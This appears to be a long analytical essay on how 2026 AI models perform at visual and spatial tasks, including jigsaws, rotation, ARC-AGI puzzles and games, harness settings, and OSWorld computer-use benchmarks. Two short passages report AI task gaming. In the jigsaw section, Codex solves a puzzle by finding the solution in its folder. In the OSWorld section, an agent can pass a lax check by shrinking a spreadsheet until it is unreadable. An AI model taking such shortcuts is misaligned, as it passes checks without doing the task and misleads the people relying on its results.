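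Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They gave 280 of the puzzles to three image generators, which could draw the answer on the picture instead of describing it. All three scored 0% on mazes and on Connect the Lines. If the main obstacle were putting the path into words, drawing should have helped most on these tasks. The result suggests that this is only part of the difficulty, though it doesn't rule out the explanation, because image generators have weaknesses of their own.

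Some errors don't fit neatly into any of the three diagnoses. In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, the blogger synthsentience reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels on the scale, and badly when it stops short. Expectation doesn't explain the difference, because the kind of scale is the same in both cases, and a shorter pointer isn't an especially fine detail. The models seem unable to follow the pointer's direction past its tip to the label, which would explain why they misread the short hour hand more often than the long minute hand.

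Lost detail better explains errors in counting objects in crowded pictures. Santelmo and colleagues note that models merge or overlook objects that are small, similar or partly hidden. The evidence favours different causes for different failures, so fixing one kind may not fix the others.

### Does writing code close the gap?

A model can use Python to crop and enlarge part of a picture, separate its colours or trace a line pixel by pixel. Moonshot AI tested five models with and without Python on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, and counted a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

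| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 34% |

Scores roughly doubled for every model. Python helped much less on MMMU-Pro, a test that depends more on academic knowledge, adding about 2 to 5 points. These results don't separate the effect of zooming and cropping from that of more elaborate image processing.

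Code can also introduce errors. When Santelmo and colleagues gave models Python for their text questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 9 points but GPT-5.4 lost 5. Models often wrote correct code but miscopied the input into it.

A program that traces a line works on the original pixels, so it avoids both the encoder's losses and the language model's priors. Its success therefore doesn't show which of them caused the failures. But models came close to the adult score within six months with the help of ordinary code, which weakens the conclusion of Chen and colleagues that progress will likely require new architectures. Basic perception may still be weak without such help. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot's in-house test of simple visual skills, the same five models scored between 47% and 60% in July 2026, with no mention of tools.

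The scores with Python are the ones to compare with time horizons, because METR's agents also have Python. Claude Fable 5 failed about one BabyVision question in ten, while adults failed one in 17. A model with even a five-hour time horizon would be expected to fail fewer than one in 60 questions of this length. But the adults' errors suggest that some questions are harder, or less clear, than their length implies.

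## Can models judge how things fit, turn and move?

To solve a jigsaw, you have to read each piece correctly and judge which edges fit together and where each piece belongs. In *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, the screenwriter John August (2026) describes spending a few hours over several days in July trying to get AI agents to solve jigsaws. He gave up with most of his puzzles unsolved.

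### August's trials

August first photographed loose pieces from a half-finished puzzle, all the right way up, and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, for five matches. Codex sensibly planned to trace the outlines, score how well each pair of edges fitted, and build up sections, but none of its matches was close and some were physically impossible. Cleaner photographs led to better outlines but no better matches. August then switched to Claude Fable 5, which proposed storing each side of a piece as a curve and measuring the gap between two curves laid together. The method is sound and the matches improved, but many were still impossible.

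August next bought a 100-piece Snoopy puzzle, numbered the back of every piece and photographed them on a blue mat. Claude separated the pieces from the background perfectly but marked many of their corners in the wrong place. It also misidentified knobs and sockets, and August corrected those errors by hand. When he turned the edge pieces over to show their colours, Claude confused fronts with backs, and it never completed the edge.

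With digital puzzles, photography was no longer a problem. Codex solved a 36-piece puzzle at the first attempt, with every piece already the right way up. It also completed a second puzzle, but when August asked how, it said it had found the solution in the folder with the pieces. It failed on a bullseye of coloured rings, putting the green centre off to one side and leaving knobs overlapping, although it could list the rings in the right order once August had told it that green was in the middle.

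Trials like these show that agents can fail at a task, but not how often they do. August's trials gave the agents generous conditions, since both could write code and had a patient helper. But he changed the photographs, the instructions and the model as he went, and he didn't time anyone. It's also unclear which human time would be the right comparison. A child puts the pieces together by hand, whereas the agents were writing software to solve a jigsaw from photographs, which could take a programmer many hours.

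August invited readers to prove him wrong, but nobody seems to have published a repeat with a model released since September 2026.

### Jigsaws with scores

*Jigsaw-Puzzles* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on puzzles cut from 1,100 photographs. The researchers chose the photographs for clarity and variety, and their stated criteria don't include whether models failed. In the hardest task, the model sees the four quarters of a picture in shuffled order and must give the correct order. There are 24 possible orders, so guessing would succeed about 4% of the time. On a subset of 220 images, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 30% right, while three people averaged 94%. The paper doesn't report how long people took.

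Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, at 71%, when it could choose from four possible orders. Guessing on the questions it would otherwise have got wrong would have raised its score only to about 48%. Lyu and colleagues noticed that when the model's first answer wasn't among the options, it rechecked and corrected that answer. It also picked the missing piece of a picture from four similar candidates 96% of the time, compared with 100% for people. But it correctly identified how two quarters of a picture joined only 57% of the time, compared with 93% for people. The model could evidently recognise what the pieces showed, but it had trouble relating them to each other.

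Four-piece puzzles soon stopped being a good test. *Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small trial in which OpenAI's o3, with tools, solved them well but struggled with nine pieces. A later informal test, *llm jigsaw*, used 20 pictures cut into squares. Models could see the finished picture and worked in a series of moves, according to the project's *Benchmark Results* page.

*JigShape* (Li, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) sets a harder problem. Its pieces have knobs and sockets, there is no finished picture to copy, and the model has to give every piece's position in one reply.

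| Test | Pieces | Model | Puzzles fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% |
| *llm jigsaw* | 9 | GPT-5.2 | 95% |
| *llm jigsaw* | 16 | GPT-5.2 | 40% |
| *llm jigsaw* | 25 | Gemini 3 Pro | 10% |
| Li and colleagues | 16 | GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Li and colleagues | 64 | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The conditions differ too much for the table to show a trend, but within each test, scores fall steeply as pieces are added. GPT-5.5 put 70% of the pieces in the right place on the 16-piece puzzles and 4% on the 64-piece ones. Claude Opus 4.8 got 8.5% right on the 16-piece puzzles, where guessing gives 6.25%. Li and colleagues didn't test people, and nobody could finish a 64-piece jigsaw in seconds.

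### Turning things round

In classic psychology experiments on mental rotation, people imagine how an object would look from another side. They usually answer within seconds, and take longer the further the object has turned. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes a purpose-built system that reproduces part of this pattern. The system can turn an object before comparing it with another, and is about as accurate as people. It makes no turns when the two objects are aligned, an average of 0.71 turns when they are 60 degrees apart, and 1.03 when they are 120 degrees apart.

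*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) gave people and general-purpose models the traditional version of the rotation task, in which two shapes are either the same or mirror images. The paper attributes the gap between people and models to models' weakness at processing a picture step by step. If that is right, the time people need for a rotation problem would still predict whether models fail it, though on a scale of seconds instead of hours.

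Some rotation problems are hard for people. In *Spatial-IQ*, Rim, Long and colleagues (2026) showed stacks of identical objects and asked how many of the visible ones would be hidden if the stack turned by 90 degrees. People were right only 46.4% of the time, so a model's low score on this question wouldn't show that it fails at something people find easy.

When the question was only how many objects were in the stack, including hidden ones that must be there to hold up the rest, people got 82.1% right and the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 17.7%. The other models included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When Rim and colleagues gave each object its own colour, scores for three of the leading models rose from about 15% to between 21% and 24%, so telling the objects apart was only part of the difficulty.

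Models can also lose track of a viewpoint without a picture, so the limits of image encoders can't be the whole explanation. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tests this using only text. People scored 100%, while Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, scored 89% on two-step problems and 62% on five-step ones.

### Predicting where things will go

The Visual Physics Comprehension Test has 100 drawings, each showing a ball above a set of ramps with three buckets at the bottom. The test-taker has to say which bucket the ball will land in. Three volunteers answered all 100 correctly, according to the *VPCT* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and republishes the test's results.

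*Knowing Is Not Seeing: Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs* compares people and models on 28 levels of a physics game designed for people. With four attempts at each level, people passed 61% on average. Without the code describing the state of the game, the best model passed nine levels, or 32%. Gemini 3 Pro did better than people when it received the state of the game as text. It could therefore reason about the motion well enough, but without that text it lacked an accurate account of the scene. The comparison slightly favors the model, because people had to judge positions by eye.

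The jigsaw, rotation and motion results all come from models released before September 2026, so they don't show that current models still fail at these tasks.

### A missing faculty or a missing exercise?

August suspects that models fail at jigsaws because they get very little practice at them in training. *Physics Context Builders* (2025) similarly attributes vision-language models' weak physical reasoning to their training data, in which captions describe scenes in general terms and rarely specify what is supporting, pushing or about to hit what. Further training on physics examples brought a fairly small model close to the best specialised systems on a standard test.

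The jigsaw evidence that August cites comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained small open models by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The models practised on photographs cut into two pieces. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at saying how the pieces were related rose from 50.4%, which is chance, to 98.9%. The full course of training used 128,000 puzzles, which is a lot of practice by human standards.

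Wang and colleagues also say that the skill generalised to larger puzzles, but the gains there were small, and a much simpler skill would explain them. A two-piece picture is either intact or swapped, so a model only has to notice whether there is a break in the middle. Suppose a model learned to recognise an intact picture and guessed among the other orders whenever it saw a break. With N possible orders, it would be right 1/N of the time because the picture was intact and another 1/N of the time by luck. The total, 2/N, is twice the chance rate, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results on restoring the whole order are very close to it.

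| Puzzle | Guessing | Recognising intact pictures, otherwise guessing | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pieces in a line | 50% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3 pieces in a line | 16.7% | 33.3% | 30.4% |
| 4 pieces in a line | 4.2% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| 4 pieces in a square | 4.2% | 8.3% | 9.0% |

The training may have taught the model only to spot a bad join, not to work out where pieces go. That would be enough to explain the match in scores, though the model could have learned more.

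Jigsaw training improved performance on other visual tasks unevenly. Models' average scores on four tests, covering skills such as counting and judging depth, rose by 0.1 to 13 points. Wang and colleagues had told the model with the largest gain to reason before answering. After training, it scored 56.7%, still below the 61.1% it had scored without jigsaw training when it answered directly. Models that answered directly gained 0.1 to 10 points.

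Li and colleagues found a similarly narrow skill in a model trained on jigsaw puzzles. After training on 6,500 puzzles, Qwen3-VL-8B placed 97% of the pieces correctly in 16-piece puzzles, but 27% with 64 pieces and 3% with 144. It had learned to rely on the shapes of the pieces. When Li and colleagues replaced the knobs and sockets with straight edges, its score on 16-piece puzzles fell to 10%. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, did worse than Qwen3-VL-8B on the original puzzles but scored 24% on the straight-edged ones, so it was making better use of the pictures.

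Li and colleagues attribute the collapse on larger puzzles to the architecture of current models, but their puzzle design suggests a simpler cause. Each interior piece has four sides, each with a knob or a socket, so only 16 patterns are possible. A 64-piece puzzle has 36 interior pieces, so many must share a pattern, and a model that ignores the picture can't tell those pieces apart. As further evidence for their explanation, Li and colleagues report that giving large puzzles extra weight in training made results worse. But that training run also cut the score on 16-piece puzzles to 56%, so the training recipe may simply have been bad.

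The kind of practice seems to matter a great deal. Rim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which initially scored 2.9%, to count stacked objects. Training on the totals alone raised its score to 40.1%, but the model then failed simpler questions about the same stacks, such as how many layers they had, and usually repeated the total instead. Training that first spelled out the intermediate steps and then rewarded correct totals raised the score to 62.6%, with large gains on the simpler questions too. The model had practised only on cubes, but it also improved on boxes and cans. It still scored 20 points below people.

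Even small models can learn to do 16-piece jigsaws, so a lack of training on a particular puzzle is the better explanation for failing at it. But a person who can fit four pieces together doesn't need separate training to fit nine, or to fit pieces with straight edges. So far, trained models have generalised little in this way on jigsaws and rather more on counting blocks. All of these models were small, and larger ones may generalise better.

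Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* argues that truly general intelligence may still be far away if new models improve dramatically at maths and code but only slightly at images. Its June 2026 tests were fairly encouraging, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems. August tried his jigsaws on the same two models a month later.

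## Can agents work out a puzzle that comes without instructions?

If agents fail at jigsaws for lack of practice, a good test of them is a puzzle that nobody can practise. The AI researcher François Chollet set out to write such puzzles in 2019, in a collection now called ARC-AGI-1 (short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence). He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and a set of small video games, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Leading models scored under 1% on the games at launch, and one scored 100% that November.

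### Grids with a hidden rule

Each puzzle in the first two tests consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one grid without a partner. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid. In an easy puzzle, the first grid of each pair might contain several shapes and the second only the largest.

Chollet made the puzzles easy for people on purpose. He defines intelligence as how efficiently someone picks up a new skill, so he wanted puzzles that need almost no prior knowledge. They contain no words and assume only basics, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. If untrained people can solve them, a lack of expertise can't explain why a model fails. Each puzzle also has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

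People do well on these puzzles, though not perfectly. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 members of the public. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports 13,405 attempts, with a 62% success rate and a median time of 2.2 minutes. The foundation's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives an average of about 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2, against 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The ARC-AGI-2 average may be well above the median because a few attempts were slow. The foundation also says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, in the sense that at least two people solved each puzzle, though one person would not necessarily solve them all.

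Models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years and then improved quickly. According to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% that December, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored only 3%, which *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* treats as evidence that general AI was not close. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% on that benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

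Practice may explain part of that rise after all. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although the prompt neither explained the code nor mentioned ARC-AGI. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on a great many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. Enough of that training would make even a puzzle with a new rule somewhat familiar.

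### One game, turn by turn

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which the foundation made harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, that means pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. Agents receive the grid as text, so they don't need to read a picture either. They are told to play the game and win, but not what winning involves or what the keys do.

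ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a public game called cd82. The player starts with a container, some paint and a small picture in the top left corner. Suppose the player tries the third key, which rotates the container, and then the fifth, which applies paint. After a few more turns, the player sees that the container's direction determines where the paint goes, and that the small picture is a target to copy. The player then rotates the container and applies paint until the result matches the target, which ends the level and starts a harder one.

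Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished all six levels, while two never got past the second, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The hard part for people is evidently working out what the game is about.

### How long people take and how often they succeed

The foundation paid members of the public about $130 to spend 90 minutes at a testing centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with no practice, and staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and the median successful attempt lasted 8.1. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of about ten people completed every level.

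The games are therefore short, but they are harder for people than reading a clock. In ARC Prize's counts for the 25 public games, people reached the end in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one of the games, but only two of 14 finished another, and the public games are easier than the rest. The forum writer momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the foundation's contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measures to get a striking result. The 100% is certainly misleading as a description of a typical person, but even at 42%, people were far ahead of the models at launch.

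Adversarial selection doesn't explain the models' low scores. The foundation discarded games that a program could win by pressing keys at random, but its paper doesn't describe discarding games that models could solve. It did choose this kind of game because it expected AI to find it hard.

### Scoring by the number of actions

An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes, not on how long it thinks. For each level it completes, the score is

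S = (h/a)²

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the median number for the people who completed that level. The foundation caps S at 1.15, gives nothing for unfinished levels and counts later levels for more. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, ARC Prize saves money by stopping an agent at five times the human number, so any completed level earns at least 4%.

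Squaring the ratio makes some scores hard to interpret. An agent could get 7.8% by finishing every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as people take, or by playing a few levels efficiently and failing the rest. A total of 0.5% is less ambiguous. Each completed level scores at least 4%, so the agent can have completed at most about an eighth of the levels, after weighting.

Claude Opus 4.6 got that score, which was the best in March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. With that horizon and a slope of 0.6, the formula predicts a 98% success rate on tasks that take people eight minutes.

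### What went wrong in 160 runs

ARC Prize next examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. It wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with these strategies, and had a person check the findings. It found three recurring errors.

In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not how it helped solve the puzzle. In the puzzle cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key rotated the container and by step 6 that another applied paint, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored 0%.

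Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a sand simulation or as Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle, and mistook another game for Breakout. It then wasted actions testing the rules of the familiar games.

A model could also win a level and still misunderstand how the game worked. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The next one required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but the model kept clicking on the outlines to fill them.

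Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and stick to it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea and then abandon it. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct. Its reasoning wasn't available from the scored runs, so ARC Prize used separate runs that prompted the model to describe its thinking.

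### What the harness discarded

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous. The score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers studied some of the model's attempts and found a simpler explanation for much of the confusion.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

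OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, and compaction replaces a history that has grown too long with a summary. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

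This fits GPT-5.5's pattern of naming the right idea and then dropping it, as a player that forgets its own conclusions would. It fits Opus 4.7's errors less well, because that model stuck with its mistakes. Memory also wasn't GPT-5.6 Sol's only problem, since its 38.3% is still well below the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored on the public games.

More elaborate software closed the rest of the gap on the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which makes the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% this way, though the researchers reran games with poor results and kept the better score. The model could evidently do most of the reasoning these games require when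 someone else's software organised the work.

### From 7.8% to 100%

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between turns and compacts long histories, much as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores under both harnesses, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the results that ARC Prize published on 4 December. All the scores below are for private games.

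| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists the 97.7% score for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming a harness, but the score must come from the adapter, because the model's Standard score was lower. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, is not in the table because it's unclear how much of the model's reasoning the harness kept.

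GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure must also come from the adapter, since a model that efficient would score far more than 62.7%. Action counts do not include the cost of thinking. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if the model played each of the 55 games once. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $15 to $20 a game.

With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so the model had improved a great deal. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that those two scores come from different harnesses. The change of harness accounted for much of the difference between Astra's two scores.

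Some models released since September still do badly. Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, although all three scored between 61% and 78% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize doesn't say which harness these models used, so forgetting may also have lowered their scores.

### Which score is the fair one?

ARC Prize argues for a neutral harness because it wants to measure the model, not the skill of the people who built software around it. In early testing described in its paper, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, tr87, but left it at 0% on another, bp35. ARC Prize concluded that hand-built strategies don't carry over to new games. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because half of the human players finished tr87 and only two of 14 finished bp35. But the worry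 is reasonable, and it applies to Schema, whose 95% score is for games that anyone can study in advance.

The adapter is different because it contains nothing about the games. Chollet made this distinction in his July reply to OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses custom-made for the test but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it tolerable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

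Astra's results also suggest that even maximum reasoning effort on each turn can't make up for losing what the model worked out on earlier turns, as happens with the Standard harness. With that harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98% and 100% at every effort level from medium up, and Constantin reports that it still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none.

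The human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. It also fits time horizons better, because METR chooses harnesses that let models use their abilities, as it did when it gave o1 a different harness. The Standard score measures the narrower skill of writing notes that a model can continue from when little else is carried over. Claude Fable 5.2 does this better than GPT-6.2 Astra, though both score close to perfect with an adapter.

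On this reading, the scores of early 2026 understated what the models could do, but probably not by enough to match what time horizons predicted. Retained reasoning and compaction tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. If they had also tripled Claude Opus 4.6's, it would have reached 1.5%. Nobody seems to have run that test on the private games, and the gain could have been larger or smaller.

### Astra's notes and Marcus's reaction

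ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it made up as it played. In a game called s5i5, it noted the current level, the direction of a central hub, the lengths of the moving parts and which control performed each operation. With notes like these, a model can work out the result of a move before making it, which helps explain why GPT-6 Astra needed so few actions.

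Schema had imposed a similar method from outside the model two months earlier. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which models were first prompted and later trained to do.

Gary Marcus, who with Ernest Davis criticised METR's chart, has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a post he labels very tentative, Marcus (2026) finds the system impressive and calls its use of such models extraordinarily vindicating. But he thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. Like the foundation, he doesn't accept success on ARC-AGI as proof of general intelligence. He expects the system to perform best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with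 open-ended work in the real world.

The private games are some evidence that the ability is robust, because the foundation wrote them to differ from anything public. But they also make the ability easier to use, since every game has the same kind of grid and the same few controls, waits for the player to move, and shows clearly when a level is complete.

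## Do agents notice what is on the screen and when it changes?

In ARC-AGI-3, nothing changes until the player acts, and the agent receives the whole grid as text. On an ordinary computer, the screen can change without the agent acting, as when a page finishes loading or a message appears and then vanishes, and the agent may have only a screenshot to work from.

### How a computer-use agent sees and acts

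Suppose the task is to turn on a seven o'clock alarm. The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, sometimes with a text list of the page's buttons and fields. To press the switch beside "7:00", the model replies with an action and a position, such as a click 540 pixels across and 812 down. The harness sends the click, pauses for a set time and takes another screenshot, from which the model has to judge whether the alarm is on.

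Errors can occur at each stage. A picture may not make clear whether a switch is on, and a text list can omit parts of the page. The model may pick the wrong switch. If the harness shrank the screenshot, a mistake in converting the coordinates puts the click in the wrong place. The application may not respond, or keystrokes may go to another window. The model may continue as if the action worked, without checking the result closely. *Tactile* (2026), a paper on better controls for such agents, lists most of these among the causes of failed steps.

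The agent also sees nothing between screenshots. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gap of 6.5 seconds between a screenshot and the resulting action on the desktop test OSWorld, and gaps of 4 to 15 seconds on Android phones. The pause after each action varies from 0 to 10 seconds across OSWorld's official scripts. The next screenshot may show a half-loaded page if the pause is too short, and a brief message can disappear before the agent sees it if the pause is too long.

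### OSWorld, a test of two-minute tasks

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld in April 2024. It has 369 tasks on a computer running Ubuntu Linux, with programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and most need fewer than ten clicks or keystrokes. A typical task is to fill the background layer of an open image with green. After each task, a program checks the final state of the computer.

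When OSWorld launched, people completed 72.4% of its tasks and the best model completed 12.2%. *OSWorld* attributes the models' low scores mainly to trouble locating things on the screen and not knowing how the programs work. A year later, the best reported result was 38.1% (*OSUniverse*, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the human score in March 2026 (Future Humanism, 2026), and scores have kept rising since. The later figures below come from R&D World (2026) and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

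| Date | Model or system | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% | *OSWorld* |
| May 2025 | Best reported result | 38.1% | *OSUniverse* |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% | Future Humanism |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | R&D World |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Yutori |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Yutori |

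The human and agent scores are only roughly comparable. The human score dates from 2024, before XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, which changed most of the instructions and scoring programs. The human testers were college students, and Epoch AI suspects that some of the slower ones were learning unfamiliar software as they went. Their 72% therefore doesn't measure how well people who use these programs every day would do.

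Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, so the best agents may be close to the highest score an honest attempt can reach. With a five-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the time-horizon formula predicts about 99% success on two-minute tasks, but Claude Fable 5 scored 86%. Faulty tasks could account for much of the difference.

Critics mostly object that a high score doesn't show that an agent handles the screen well. About 15% of the tasks need only a text command line, and in another 30% an agent can replace most of the clicking with short programs. In other tasks, the hardest part is guessing what an ambiguous instruction means. Some of the checks are also lax. One task is to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet whose cells are too big, but an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% still passes.

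Success scores also don't measure speed. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) compared 16 agents with the shortest routes that people could find, and even the best agents took many more steps. Su and colleagues add that tests of this kind miss timing failures because they pause for so long that the screen has usually settled by the time the agent looks again.

### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released its successor test, described in *OSWORLD 2.0*, in June 2026. It has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times longer than in the previous test. Many of the failures still happen within seconds, at a pop-up or a notification.

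XLANG Lab built working copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so that it could control their contents and send new messages while the agent worked. In some tasks the agent can also ask a simulated user questions. Two people completed each task to confirm that it was possible. In one task, the agent has to claim expenses for a conference trip. It must read the travel policy, find receipts in an email inbox, match them to bank charges, look up an employee number in an old claim, and fill in and submit the form. One run took 493 steps across five applications and earned 76% of the credit.

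Each task has about 27 scoring checkpoints. A task counts as fully completed only if the final state passes all of them, while the average credit includes partly finished work. The December results are from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

| Model | Reported | Fully completed | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | by December 2026 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | by December 2026 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
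| GPT-5.6 Sol | by December 2026 | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | June 2026 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | June 2026 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | June 2026 | 2.8% | 21.5% |

The top score is uncertain because another leaderboard entry for Claude Opus 5, with the same effort level and tools, scored 31.4%.

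Models released since September have done better, but their developers report only average credit, and only on the tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists scores on the revised OSWorld 2.1 of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline tasks of version 2.0, so the newer version may be somewhat easier. The 89.3% is also not the share of tasks completed, which can be much lower than average credit. Claude Opus 5 earned 77.7% of the credit but finished fewer than half the tasks.

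In the June results, success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and none of those over 163 minutes. But XLANG Lab argues that for short tasks, the time people need is a poor predictor of how hard the task is for agents. Of the tasks that take people under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. The lab attributes this to tasks that require quick reactions or a careful look at an image.

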